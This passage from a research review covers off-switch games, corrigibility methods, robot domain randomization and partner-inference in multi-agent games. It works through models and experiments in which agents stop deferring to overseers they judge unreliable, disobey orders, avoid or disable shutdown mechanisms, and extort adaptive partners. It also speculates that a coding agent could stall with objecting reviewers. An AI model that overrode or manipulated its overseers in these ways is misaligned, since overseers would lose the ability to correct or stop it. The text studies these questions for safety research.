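Deferring to a perfect overseer has an expected payoff of 6 points. Acting alone earns 2 points, so deferring is better only when *a*, the probability that the overseer is right, is above 0.6. An agent that infers that its overseer is right only half the time expects 1 point from deferring, so it stops deferring.

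Now suppose half the reviewers are right 95% of the time and the other half only 50%. An agent that can't tell them apart expects 3.25 points from deferring and 2 from acting alone, so it defers to everyone. An agent that can tell them apart defers to the skilled reviewers for 5.5 points and acts alone with the others for 2, which averages 3.75. Telling reviewers apart makes the agent more useful on average, but it also ends the unskilled reviewers' control over it. As with the posterior threshold for shirking, the agent switches abruptly, and it stops deferring when the probability that the reviewer is skilled falls below about 22%.

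The same threshold applies if the agent has already received an order to stop. If the reviewer is right half the time, the order carries no information, so the action still has a 60% chance of being good and going ahead still gains 2 points on average. If the reviewer is right 95% of the time, the order lowers that chance to about 7%, and going ahead loses about 8.5 points on average.

The threshold of 0.6 is the agent's confidence that the action is good. If that confidence, *p*, is at least a half, deferring beats acting alone when the overseer's accuracy, *a*, is greater than *p*. An agent that is 99% sure defers only to overseers who are right more than 99% of the time. If agents become more capable and justifiably more confident, they will defer to fewer people under this rule. An overconfident agent will also defer to fewer people, but without justification.

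A lenient overseer poses no such problem for this agent. A reviewer who approves everything never blocks a good action, so deferring to them is worth 2, the same as acting alone. Deferring is better if they catch even a few bad actions. The score-maximizing agent shirked when lenient overseers failed to catch it, whereas this agent overrides people who wrongly block good actions. A test that varied only leniency could therefore miss the assistance agent's conditional compliance.

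Making the agent less confident is a possible fix, but it can also make the agent less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who builds a robot for an unknown customer. The robot creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has about the customer. Extra uncertainty makes it more willing to wait but reduces its value, and the reduction is larger when it has more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that, when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

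Even a perfectly rational overseer may not get deference if the agent knows something the overseer doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a user who wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether its code is legacy code for 1.0 or modern code for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

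| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user's best response is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average of 1 point. If the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is 1.75 points. The agent bypasses the user on legacy code because that code does little harm when it fails. The user can't take this into account without knowing which kind of code it is.

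Garber and colleagues show that an agent that can tell the user everything it has observed can leave the decision to the user without losing any value. Tailoring help to a user can therefore support the user in correcting the agent. In the earlier example, a plain-language explanation that raised a reviewer's accuracy from 50% to 75% would raise the value of deferring from 1 to 3.5, well above the value of acting alone. But partial measures are less dependable. In some cases that Garber and colleagues construct, giving the human more information or allowing limited communication makes the best agent defer less.

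### Obeying people who make mistakes

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, extend the problem to a long series of orders. At each step, the human orders an action, and the robot either follows the order or does what it thinks the human would really prefer. They prove that the best robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. With anyone else, it eventually obeys only the orders that are best for that person. The worse someone's orders are, the more the robot can gain in the long run by disobeying, which is a direct argument for conditional compliance.

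One of the modeled robots acts the same whatever skill it attributes to the human, but it still fails the criterion because it obeys a clumsy overseer less often than a careful one. This robot uses maximum likelihood, choosing whichever preferences best explain the orders so far and ignoring any prior belief about those preferences. If it misjudges how error-prone the human is, its estimates of all the preferences grow or shrink by the same factor, so its ranking of the actions doesn't change. But as it learns the person's preferences, it too ends up following only their best orders, and a clumsy overseer gives fewer of those.

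Milli and colleagues also simulated robots with a wrong idea of what people care about. When the robot's model left out things that mattered to the human, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant things, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err toward obedience.

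As a safeguard, they suggest that the robot obey the first ten orders, say, while checking how often its own model would have led it to obey if each order had been the first it received. A low rate suggests that the model is missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this improved the performance of robots whose models left out something important.

### Errors that the agent cannot see

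Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the proofs no longer apply when the robot's model is wrong, which is when an off switch is most needed. (CIRL is short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) In his example, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which value the risky option has. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot believe that the −50 is +54. The faulty robot always takes the risky option, so it loses 50 in 5% of all cases. These losses lower the average score by 2.5 points, more than the human can make up in the other cases.

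Adding a shutdown button doesn't help. The faulty robot is uncertain about the human's preferences, as the theory recommends, but it believes carrying on is best under every possibility it considers. Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problem. An agent that wrongly concludes that a competent reviewer is guessing would dismiss all of that reviewer's protests as noise, including protests about this mistake.

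Building in obedience to the shutdown button works only while the robot can't avoid the button. The human can then order the safe option and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which yields an average of 0.9 points. If the faulty robot can go around the place where the button works, it does. A large reward for shutting down makes even a sound robot switch itself off. A reward that exactly compensates the robot for shutting down makes it indifferent to the button, so it will avoid the button for even a trivial gain.

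Carey also finds a weakness in the safeguard proposed by Milli and colleagues. A robot might be unable to distinguish a good action from a bad one and record both as the same action. Its predictions of the human's orders would then look perfect, so it would pass the check, but it would take the bad action every time. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would never shut down.

The theorems of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hold under their assumptions, and Carey shows what can happen when those assumptions fail. Carey's objection seems to matter more when overseers are chosen at random, because an agent that meets a new reviewer each time has little evidence to correct a mistaken first impression. Carey instead proposes a small shutdown module that overrides the rest of the system and is simple enough for engineers to verify. The system must also have no incentive to remove or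 avoid the module. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach, giving the agent a few separate objectives that guarantee corrigibility in a version of the off-switch game.

### Acceptance that does not depend on the estimate

*Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a way to remove the incentive to resist correction. Each action the agent takes comes with a choice to accept or reject any update that arrives through the proper channel, and rejecting is free. Let *Q(s, x, reject)* be the agent's estimate of the total future reward for taking action *x* in situation *s* and rejecting updates. The new reward is

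R(s, x, choice) = Q(s, x, reject) + δ · [choice = accept]

The bracket equals 1 if the agent accepts and 0 if it rejects, and δ is a small positive bonus. The agent considers only this immediate reward, because the estimate *Q* already includes the future.

Accepting and rejecting now have the same *Q*, so accepting is always better by exactly δ. If the agent values an action at 2 points and δ is 0.1, rejecting is worth 2 and accepting 2.1. If it mistakenly values the action at 54, rejecting is worth 54 and accepting 54.1. The agent's opinion of its overseer can affect *Q*, but it affects both choices equally, so the incentive to accept is the same however good or bad the agent thinks the overseer is.

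The agent also has no reason to disable the channel if doing so means giving up any reward. *Q* is already calculated as if updates will be rejected with no loss of reward, so giving up reward to prevent them only lowers the total. The agent also gains nothing by provoking corrections, since it receives δ for choosing to accept whether or not an update arrives. An ordinary bonus for obeying lacks these properties. If an unrequested edit is worth 3 points, a bonus of 1 for undoing it is too small to make the agent undo it, while a bonus of 10 rewards the agent for creating edits just to undo them.

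Results in small simulated worlds were encouraging. In one, an agent had to cross a tile that sent a proper shutdown signal 90% of the time. Agents trained with the transformation accepted shutdown in about 90% of the 64 training runs, which was nearly every time the signal came. Agents with ordinary rewards, or with an added reward for shutting down, accepted it in less than 10%. When an agent couldn't refuse the signal and this was the only active shutdown tile, it disabled the tile in about 80% of runs, much as Carey's argument predicts. In another world, picking certain fruit could trigger an update to the agent's goal. Agents that couldn't refuse updates largely avoided that fruit, while agents trained with the transformation accepted at least 95% of updates.

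*Corrigibility Transformation* reports no tests on language-model agents, and its guarantee has gaps that matter for them. If blocking the channel has no downside for the agent, the agent has no incentive to leave it open. The agent's ordinary work can also still depend on the reviewer, which may or may not be welcome. Finally, the method is designed for updates and shutdowns that take effect once the agent accepts them. An order to undo an edit requires further action from the agent, so accepting the order wouldn't ensure that the edit is undone. A developer could narrow this last gap by having separate software revert the edit whenever an authorized reviewer asks.

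## Robot experiments: policies that infer the physics they are in

Robots face harder tasks than coin tosses and slot machines. Roboticists have long used dynamics randomization, which varies the simulated physics between training episodes, so that the real robot's physics are more likely to resemble some that the policy has trained on. Most roboticists just want the robot to work, whether the policy ignores the variation or identifies the physics it is in. But a few teams checked which their policies had learned to do.

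### Pushing a puck

Peng and colleagues trained their simulated arm to push a puck to within 7 centimeters of a randomly chosen target. The reward was −1 for each step with the puck off target and 0 otherwise. The simulator randomized 95 parameters. It drew masses and friction once per episode, which lasted about four seconds. Each segment of the arm could have between a quarter and four times its normal mass, and the puck's friction could vary by a factor of 50.

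The policy received the positions and velocities of the arm and puck, but not the physical settings. Its memory was an LSTM, a network that carries a summary of past inputs from one step to the next. Learning was easier because a second network, which estimated future reward during training, did receive the settings.

The team compared this policy with three others that had no memory, one of which received its last eight states and actions as extra input:

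| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Trials on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, randomized physics | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last eight states and actions, randomized physics | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| No memory, randomized physics | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, fixed physics | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomization made the largest difference, raising the memoryless policy's success rate on the real arm from zero to two-thirds. Adding memory raised the rate to 89%, but with so few trials, chance may account for part of that gain.

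Peng and colleagues attribute the gain to the policy's ability to infer the physics from its recent history, but memory could also have helped by averaging out noisy sensor readings. When the team left simulated sensor noise out of training, the memory policy's success rate on the real arm fell to 25%. It fell less when they fixed the puck's friction during training (to 48%) or the masses of the arm's segments (to 64%).

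In another test, Peng and colleagues stuck a packet of chips under the puck, and the memory policy still succeeded 91% of the time. It could therefore cope with an unfamiliar surface, but a policy with a single, robust way of pushing could do that too. The team didn't examine what the memory contained.

### Turning a block in a robot hand

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to one requested orientation after another (*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, 2018). They trained it entirely in simulation, varying masses by up to 50%, surface friction by up to 30%, and the block's dimensions by up to 5%. They also added sensor noise, delays and small random pushes. A trial on the real hand ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one turn without completing it, or completed 50 turns.

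Each policy had ten trials on the real hand. The median number of turns in a row was 13 for the policy trained with full randomization, 2 for one trained without randomized physics, and 0 for one trained without any randomization. The researchers alternated between these policies during testing, so wear on the hand shouldn't explain the difference. With randomization, training took about 100 years of simulated experience to reach the same performance in simulation that took about 3 years without it.

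Memory also made a large difference. The policy with a median of 13 turns had a memory, in the form of an LSTM. The median for a memoryless policy was 3.5 turns when the network that estimated future reward during training had a memory, and 3 when it did not. The memoryless policies often got stuck and ran out of time. This comparison is less reliable than the one for randomization, because the researchers tested the three policies at different times and repairs sometimes changed the hand in between. Results also varied greatly between trials. The policy with memory completed all 50 turns in one trial and only one turn in another.

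A footnote in the paper reports that in a simulation without randomization, policies with and without memory learned equally fast and performed equally well. So memory helped because conditions varied, not just because a network with memory is more powerful. But this simulation also lacked the added noise and delays, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from inferring the physics.

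For more direct evidence, Andrychowicz and colleagues tried to predict the block's size from the policy's memory. After five seconds of simulated handling, they could tell whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases, compared with 50% by guessing. No block differed from the average size by more than 5%. The policy's inputs included the positions of the fingertips and the block but not the block's size, and the policy was not explicitly trained to record it.

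### Reading the physics from a policy's memory

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, studied a policy's memory more systematically. A standard program computed the moves, and OpenAI's robot hand had to carry them out. The researchers used automatic domain randomization, which widens the ranges of the simulated properties as training proceeds.

Their best policy trained for months and averaged about 27 successful moves on the real hand. The test sequence required 43, and the hand completed it in two of ten trials. A policy trained for about two weeks with manually chosen randomization ranges averaged 1.8 moves, and one trained for the same time with automatically chosen ranges averaged 3.8. These counts come from a cube with built-in sensors that tracked its faces. When the best policy relied on cameras alone, it averaged about 13 moves.

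Akkaya and colleagues built probes to find out what the policy's memory contained. An LSTM carries two lists of numbers from one step to the next. The researchers added these lists together and fed the sum to a small separate network with one hidden layer of 64 units, which predicted whether a property of the simulated world was above or below its average. They trained each probe on memory states from many simulated worlds, all recorded at the same moment in the episode, and tested it on new worlds. The moments ranged from the first step to nearly ten seconds in.

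At the first step, the probes did little better than guessing. Their accuracy then rose to over 80% for the cube's size but stayed between 50% and 60% for its mass. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy's memory retains what matters for the task, since a larger cube makes a face harder to turn than a heavier one does. A policy that turned plain blocks stored more information about mass in its memory. It tossed the block around, so it needed to avoid using too much force.

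This explanation is plausible, but how easily the hand can detect each property could also matter. Fingers that grip a larger cube are farther apart, which directly indicates its size. Tossing a block makes its mass more important but also easier to detect.

The researchers then divided the range of cube sizes into eight equal parts and had a probe assign a probability to each. If all eight parts are equally likely to contain the true size, the uncertainty is 3 bits, and each bit of information halves the number of equally likely parts. The probe gained about 0.9 bits in less than five seconds, and its uncertainty leveled off at about 2 bits, equivalent to four equally likely parts. Akkaya and colleagues conclude that the policy stores only as much information as it needs to act well. But they trained this probe on memory states from 4.8 seconds into the episode, so it may have missed information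 that the network stored differently later.

The probe identified block size more accurately from the memories of policies trained with wider randomization. Its accuracy was 68%, 75%, 79% and 83% for four block-turning policies, ordered from the narrowest ranges to the widest. This is the pattern we would expect if varied conditions push a policy to identify its surroundings. However, the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer, from less than a day for the first to nearly two weeks for the third, so longer training could have produced some of the increase.

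### Erasing the memory, changing the physics and breaking a joint

As with the slot-machine networks of Mikulik and colleagues, being able to read information from the policy's memory doesn't prove that the policy uses it. For example, the size of the cube affects where the fingers go, so a record of finger positions would reveal the size even if the policy never used that information.

Akkaya and colleagues therefore also tested how the policy behaved when they changed something mid-trial. They ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the cube 50 times, each time bringing a different face to the top. Without interference, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later flips took about 4 seconds. These averages include only trials that reached all 50 flips. Otherwise, trials in the hardest simulated worlds would have dropped out along the way, and even a policy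 that never adapted would have seemed to speed up.

In one version of the test, the researchers erased the policy's memory after the 10th and 30th flips but left the physics alone. The next flip took longer, and later flips got faster again. The hand rarely dropped the cube, probably because it already had a good grip. The slowdown shows that the policy relies on its memory, though the memory may contain much besides the physics, such as how the cube has just been moving.

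In a second version, the researchers kept the memory and drew new physics. Flips again slowed and then recovered, but the hand failed more often than after the memory was erased. Akkaya and colleagues think the policy was still acting in ways that suited the old physics. If so, outdated information did more harm than no information. The sudden change in the cube's size or weight may instead have loosened the hand's grip, whatever the memory contained. Testing a memoryless policy on the same change would help separate these explanations.

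The third version disabled a random joint in the hand. Failures jumped and then gradually became less common, although the policy never did quite as well as in trials where the joint had been broken from the start. The researchers suggest that the memory may have become harder to change after ten flips with a working joint, or that the policy may have had less time to learn about the broken one. The falling failure rate is weaker evidence of adaptation than the faster flips, because trials in the most difficult worlds tended to end early and were then no longer counted.

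On the real robot hand, information in the memory also seemed to fade. The policy appeared more likely to drop the cube after being stuck on one face for a while. Akkaya and colleagues suspect that the memory had lost its information about flipping because the cube had barely moved for several seconds. They didn't measure this effect.

Together, the probes and the interventions are good evidence that the policy adapted to the physics, but they don't show which of the decoded properties it used. To show that it used the cube's size, for example, researchers would have to change only the part of the memory that encodes size and check whether the hand moved as if the cube were larger or smaller.

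### Policies with a built-in estimate

Engineers can also build the identification step into the robot. *PrivilegedDreamer* describes the usual method, which is to give a policy the true physical parameters during training, then replace them with estimates from recent history when the robot is in use. Peng and colleagues describe a system in which Yu and colleagues trained one network to estimate properties such as mass and friction and another to choose actions based on those estimates.

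This approach is called explicit system identification, and Peng and colleagues chose an LSTM partly to avoid it. An engineer who builds an explicit estimator has to decide in advance which properties to estimate, and may miss some that matter in the real world.

The true values may also be impossible to recover. *Not Only Domain Randomization* (Ding, 2021) gives the example of a robot with more friction in one joint and less mass in some of its parts. The two changes can cancel out, so the robot moves as it did before. This ambiguity is a problem for an engineer who wants to know the friction, but it needn't affect how well a policy performs, because settings that produce the same movements also call for the same actions.

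Ding therefore uses a network to compress the physical parameters into a short code instead of trying to recover each value. A second network uses the code to predict the robot's next observation. In a new environment, a search procedure finds the code whose predictions best fit the robot's observations so far, and the policy receives that code as an extra input. Ding reports that this worked better in simulated tasks than randomization alone or conventional identification.

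The approach is still in use. *Phys2Real* (2025) combines two sets of estimates, one from an AI model that interprets images and one from the robot's own interactions, and gives the result to the policy.

A built-in estimate makes it much easier to check whether the policy uses the information. An engineer can give the policy a false value for friction and see whether its movements change. This is worth checking because a policy may receive physical information and make little use of it. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) gave its policy an encoded description of the simulated physics, and slightly widened the randomization to encourage the policy to make better use of the description. This reasoning fits Lange and Sprekeler's finding that adapting is worthwhile only if conditions vary enough between episodes.

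### Robots that did not need to identify the physics

Sometimes one behavior is good enough for all the physical conditions a robot will face. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work in which a policy learned to pivot an object in a robot's gripper under varied friction and delay. The policy had no memory, but it learned a robust strategy that also worked on the real robot.

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) found that a four-legged robot did not need randomization in training. They trained memoryless policies to walk with several gaits in a simulation with fixed physics, and these policies worked on the real robot without further training. While trotting, the robot could carry an extra 10 kilograms without falling. It also stayed upright when the researchers delayed its control signals by 16 milliseconds, compared with a normal delay of less than 4.

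A policy without memory can't build up an estimate of the load over time, but it can react to the load's effects. If extra weight makes the robot's body sag, the policy can correct the posture without working out how heavy the load is.

This worked partly because of the motor settings. Xie and colleagues used soft settings, which let a leg give way when it met unexpected resistance, so errors in the simulation mattered less. When they made the motors four times as stiff, the trotting policy failed on the real robot, even with the physics randomized during training. Randomization also didn't help a pacing policy that received no information about the speed of the robot's body, and the robot often fell sideways. Xie and colleagues concluded that randomization was "neither necessary nor sufficient" in some cases.

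With soft motors, the policy had little to gain from identifying the physics. But in the two-system example from Fujinami and colleagues, the controller had to use its history. Whether a robot needs to identify its surroundings therefore depends on how engineers design the task as well as how much they vary the conditions.

Unnecessary randomization also lowered the trotting robot's top speed from 1.1 to 0.9 meters per second. But randomization could help when it targeted a specific weakness. When Xie and colleagues randomized only the control delay, up to 20 milliseconds, the longest delay the robot could tolerate rose from 17 to 32 milliseconds. They recommend randomizing only the properties that matter.

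Engineers don't always know which properties those are. *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a legged robot that failed after training with the usual set of randomized properties. The researchers traced the problem to static friction, the force that keeps a joint from starting to move, and added it to the randomization. When they trained a policy without static friction and added it only in further training, the policy failed, probably because the earlier training had left it stuck in behavior that small adjustments couldn't change.

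### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Recent robots can adapt to much larger changes than a heavier cube. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025), a paper from the robotics company Skild AI, describes one policy trained on about 100,000 computer-generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The policy doesn't receive a description of the body it controls. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with a memory that spans many seconds and persists after a fall. Training episodes could contain several attempts, so the policy could earn more reward by learning from early failures.

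The researchers tested LocoFormer in simulation on ten existing robots that hadn't appeared in training. The score was the average distance covered toward a goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. LocoFormer scored 0.96 immediately and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, close to the 0.99 of policies trained separately for each robot. A policy that was given a description of the robot's geometry but had only a short memory scored 0.78. A policy with the same training as LocoFormer but an older type of memory network scored 0.37. Varied training and some form of memory were therefore not enough for good adaptation, and the type of network mattered a great deal.

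On real robots, the policy adapted to damage it had never encountered in training. When the researchers locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forward, then shifted its weight and walked on the other three legs within two to three seconds. When they cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before it found a way to walk on the stumps. A wheeled robot switched to walking when its wheels locked and went back to rolling when they were released.

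Liu, Pathak and Agarwal also looked at the network's internal activity in 4,096 simulated runs with four humanoid robots. The activity looked similar for all four during the first second, but by five seconds it had formed a separate cluster for each robot. The researchers take this as a sign that the policy builds up a stable internal model of the body it controls. The clusters are weaker evidence than the recovery from damage, because different bodies also move differently and send different sensor readings to the network, which alone could separate the activity.

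Some robots now act in order to learn about the physics they are in. *Learning What Matters* (2026) gives robots an objective that encourages informative exploration. In its manipulation experiment, the robot lifted an object to probe its mass and scrubbed with it to probe its friction. The agent in the worked example did something similar when it shirked once to find out how strict its overseer was, but its only motive was its ordinary reward, with no added objective for exploration.

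*IDEA* (2026) instead aims to make groups of controlled machines insensitive to differences between simulated and real physics. One reason it gives is that policies that infer the physics from their history rely heavily on complex memory networks. It also says that randomization alone often slows training.

*SleepWalking* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared giving a policy an explicit estimate of its motion and terrain with training it to keep that information in its own memory. The policy controlled a simulated humanoid robot that had to climb stairs and slopes without terrain sensors. In an earlier design, DreamWaQ, one network estimates the robot's velocity, summarizes the terrain, and passes both to the policy. Pan and colleagues instead trained the policy's memory to hold enough information for a temporary extra network to reconstruct the robot's motion and the terrain. They removed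 that network after training, so the policy never received an explicit estimate.

The new policy reached harder terrain than DreamWaQ, with a peak average difficulty level of 5.5 compared with 4.8. It also needed 44% less computation per step. A policy that received a map of the terrain reached 5.9. But DreamWaQ matched the requested forward speed more closely than the new policy did.

The robot's internal estimate of the terrain took time to form. When its foot first hit a stair, the reconstructed slope was 0.175 radians, although the true slope was about 0.3. Less than half a second later, the estimate had overshot to more than 0.5. It moved toward the true value about a second after the collision, once the robot had a foot firmly on the first step.

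Pan and colleagues also fitted linear probes to each layer of the network to test how well they could recover this information. They scored the probes on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. In the last layer before the action, the probes scored 0.66 for the true forward slope and 0.93 for the policy's own reconstruction of it, so the information was still present there, including the errors in the policy's estimate. This makes it more likely that the policy uses the estimate, but the estimate could be present in the last layer without affecting the robot's steps. Pan and colleagues also trained the memory specifically to keep this information, so their result doesn't show how much a policy would retain from randomized training alone.

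## Game experiments: agents trained with randomly drawn partners

Training with randomly drawn game partners is a closer test of what randomized overseers might teach than training a robot hand on cubes with randomized friction. A partner, much like an overseer, chooses its own actions and responds to the agent's, whereas a cube's friction doesn't depend on how well the hand has adapted to it. Partners and overseers also differ, however. Agents in these experiments often learned to tell their partners apart. They used this knowledge to be more helpful to partners who shared their reward, but they also learned which partners they could exploit when their interests conflicted.

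### Opponents without labels

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents to play 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 points and the other player loses 1. Defecting always earns a player one more point in the current round, but two players who always cooperate earn far more than two who always defect.

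Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a simple fixed opponent. Each fixed opponent had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The researchers drew each probability at random between 0 and 1. The agents received no label for their opponent, so they had to judge it from the history of the game.

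The best response (the strategy that earns the most) depends on the opponent. If all five numbers are 0.5, the opponent cooperates half the time whatever the agent does, so defecting averages 1 point per round and cooperating averages 0. If the opponent plays tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the agent's last move, constant cooperation earns 100 points over the game and constant defection earns 2. The opponent that ignores defection is like the lenient reviewer, and the one that copies it is like the strict reviewer.

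Weis and colleagues tested whether agents adapted within a game by training some only against the random fixed opponents and then testing them against particular ones. Within a single game, these agents worked out how the opponent behaved and switched to the best response. They adapted through memory, as the slot-machine networks of Mikulik and colleagues did.

Agents trained on the full mix of opponents treated different kinds of opponents differently. Partway through training, they opened games by pressuring the opponent to cooperate on unequal terms, which made other learning agents cooperate more. But they mostly defected against fixed opponents that didn't play something like tit for tat. By the end of training, pairs of learning agents reliably cooperated with each other. This held for ten random seeds and for two training methods: A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and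 the researchers' own method, in which the agent uses a network to predict how the game will continue and favors moves with high predicted reward.

With overseers in place of opponents, this pattern would be conditional compliance, and it appeared although nobody rewarded the agents for classifying opponents.

### Supplying the identity, or removing the variety

Weis and colleagues repeated the training but gave the agent its opponent's identity at the start of each game. The agent saw a fixed opponent's five numbers (as log-probabilities), or a row of zeros if the opponent was another learning agent. Learning agents now ended up defecting against each other. The researchers argue that an agent that already knows its opponent doesn't need to learn to adapt during the game. Its opponent then can't influence it by cooperating or retaliating, so neither has a reason to cooperate.

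Telling an agent its overseer's type might similarly teach it a fixed response to each label. The coding agent could start shirking at the first correction if the label indicated a lenient reviewer, and it might not notice if the label was wrong. But leaving out the label doesn't prevent identification. Without labels, the agents in the main experiment had to learn to identify opponents from their behavior.

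In another version, the researchers removed the fixed opponents, so each agent trained only against one other learning agent. For their own method, they also prepared the network with random moves instead of games between random fixed opponents. These agents defected against each other too. Without varied opponents, they had no incentive to learn to infer whom they were playing.

This supports the idea that varied partners teach an agent to identify which one it faces. But it doesn't show that a single overseer would be safer, because the agents that had no need to identify anyone ended up defecting.

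### Extorting an agent that adapts

An agent that adapts to its opponent can also be manipulated by it. Suppose the opponent always defects after the agent defects, and cooperates 70% of the time after the agent cooperates. The agent loses 1 point by cooperating, but this raises the chance that the opponent cooperates in the next round from 0 to 70%. The agent gets 2 points when the opponent cooperates, so it gains 0.4 points on average by cooperating, and its best response is to cooperate in every round but the last. The agent then averages 0.4 points per round, while the extorting opponent averages 1.3.

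Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to adapt to fixed opponents, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one and took the larger share of the reward, earning about 0.9 points per round with the researchers' own method and about 1.25 with A2C. Two extorting agents trained against each other pushed each other toward cooperation. With A2C, which the researchers ran with five seeds, some of these pairs later returned to mutual defection.

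Suppose the frozen agent is a deployed AI agent and the extorting player is its overseer. If the agent adapts to rewards and penalties during an episode, a legitimate overseer can easily steer it, but so can anyone else who can reward it.

The opposite arrangement may be more worrying. During training, an AI agent's weights change over many episodes, while a human reviewer adapts within each one. That makes the agent the extorting player. A coding agent might learn to fix bugs promptly for reviewers who accept its unrequested edits and to stall with those who object, until they stop objecting. Weis and colleagues didn't test anything like this. It would be harder for the agent to train a fixed grader that forgets earlier exchanges in this way, because nothing the agent does in one exchange could affect how the grader judges the next.

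### Learning about a partner when it matters

Cooperative games show what agents do with the same ability when both players want the same outcome. Many studies use Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points by delivering soup.

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a new partner in each episode. Partners differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and the agent could decide which of these jobs its partner did. The researchers rewarded the agent for soups and, early in training, for some intermediate steps, but never for judging its partner.

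The agent learned to give each partner more of the tasks that partner did faster. It delivered more soup than an agent without memory or one trained with a single partner. The test partners were meant to have new combinations of speeds, but two of the five speeds used in testing had also appeared in training.

Linear probes could decode partners' speeds from the agent's memory, and the probes became more accurate during the episode. They were much less accurate for agents that trained with varied partners but couldn't assign them jobs. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that an agent learns about its partner when it can use the information, as the formal models would predict.

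However, the probes also did better on agents trained with only one partner than on agents that couldn't assign jobs, even though the single-partner agents had never needed to compare speeds. Assigning a partner's jobs may simply make its speed easier to observe.

A partner swap gave stronger evidence that the agent used what it had learned about its partner. Halfway through some episodes, the researchers replaced a partner that was fast at preparing ingredients with one that was fast at serving. Soup production fell, then recovered as the agent moved the new partner to serving. This agent had trained with similar swaps.

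Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained agents that could sense only their own location, their orientation and what they were holding. Their partners ranged from reliable to erratic. An agent trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for one trained with a single partner and 1.08 for one without memory. Part of the difference could come from learning a way of cooking that works with many kinds of partner, but the result suggests that agents can adapt even when most cues are hidden.

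Agents can adapt to a partner's skill as well as its preferred job. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in many kitchens with partners taken from early, middle and late stages of their own training. A linear classifier could predict the partner's stage from the agent's internal state, and its accuracy increased during the episode. In one kitchen, the agent tended to put an onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, expecting the partner to add another. With an unskilled partner, it more often used the onion to fill a different pot, so that at least one soup would get made.

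The agent tailored its help to its partner, but the experiment doesn't show how much of this came from training with varied partners. Zhang and colleagues also trained the agent to predict what would happen next in the game, which encourages it to keep track of its partner. The comparison agent whose internal state didn't reveal the partner's skill was trained with neither varied partners nor the prediction task.

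### Scores with unfamiliar partners

Population training is a common way to prepare an agent for partners it hasn't met. Researchers train a varied set of partners, freeze them, and draw one for each of the agent's training episodes. Other methods add a way to infer the partner's type, or train the agent on records of how to respond to different partners. A fair comparison uses held-out partners, which play no part in the agent's training.

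TALENTS, the method in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), infers a type explicitly. It sorts recorded play into clusters, each representing a type of partner, and trains an agent to respond to each cluster. With a new partner, it predicts what each type would do next and gives more weight to the types that predict well. For type *c*, the update is

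new weight ∝ old weight · exp(−η · loss_c)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the partner's actual move under type *c*, and η sets the learning speed. When η is 1, the update is Bayes' rule.

After each update, TALENTS also redistributes a small fraction of the total weight equally among the types, in case the partner changes. Suppose there are two types, A and B, and every move is four times as likely under one as under the other. After 100 moves typical of A, an agent using Bayes' rule alone would need 100 moves typical of B to consider the types equally likely. If it redistributed a tenth of the weight after every move, it would favor B after two. In tests where the partner changed halfway through, a version of TALENTS without redistribution failed to update its belief and earned less in the second half. An agent that can identify partners may therefore keep acting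 on an outdated guess.

*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a transformer of the same name that chooses actions based on its last five episodes with its current partner, without naming the partner's type. It learned by imitating 36 agents, each trained to work well with a particular partner. Wang and colleagues also tested PACE, an earlier method that learns to predict which of its training partners it is facing.

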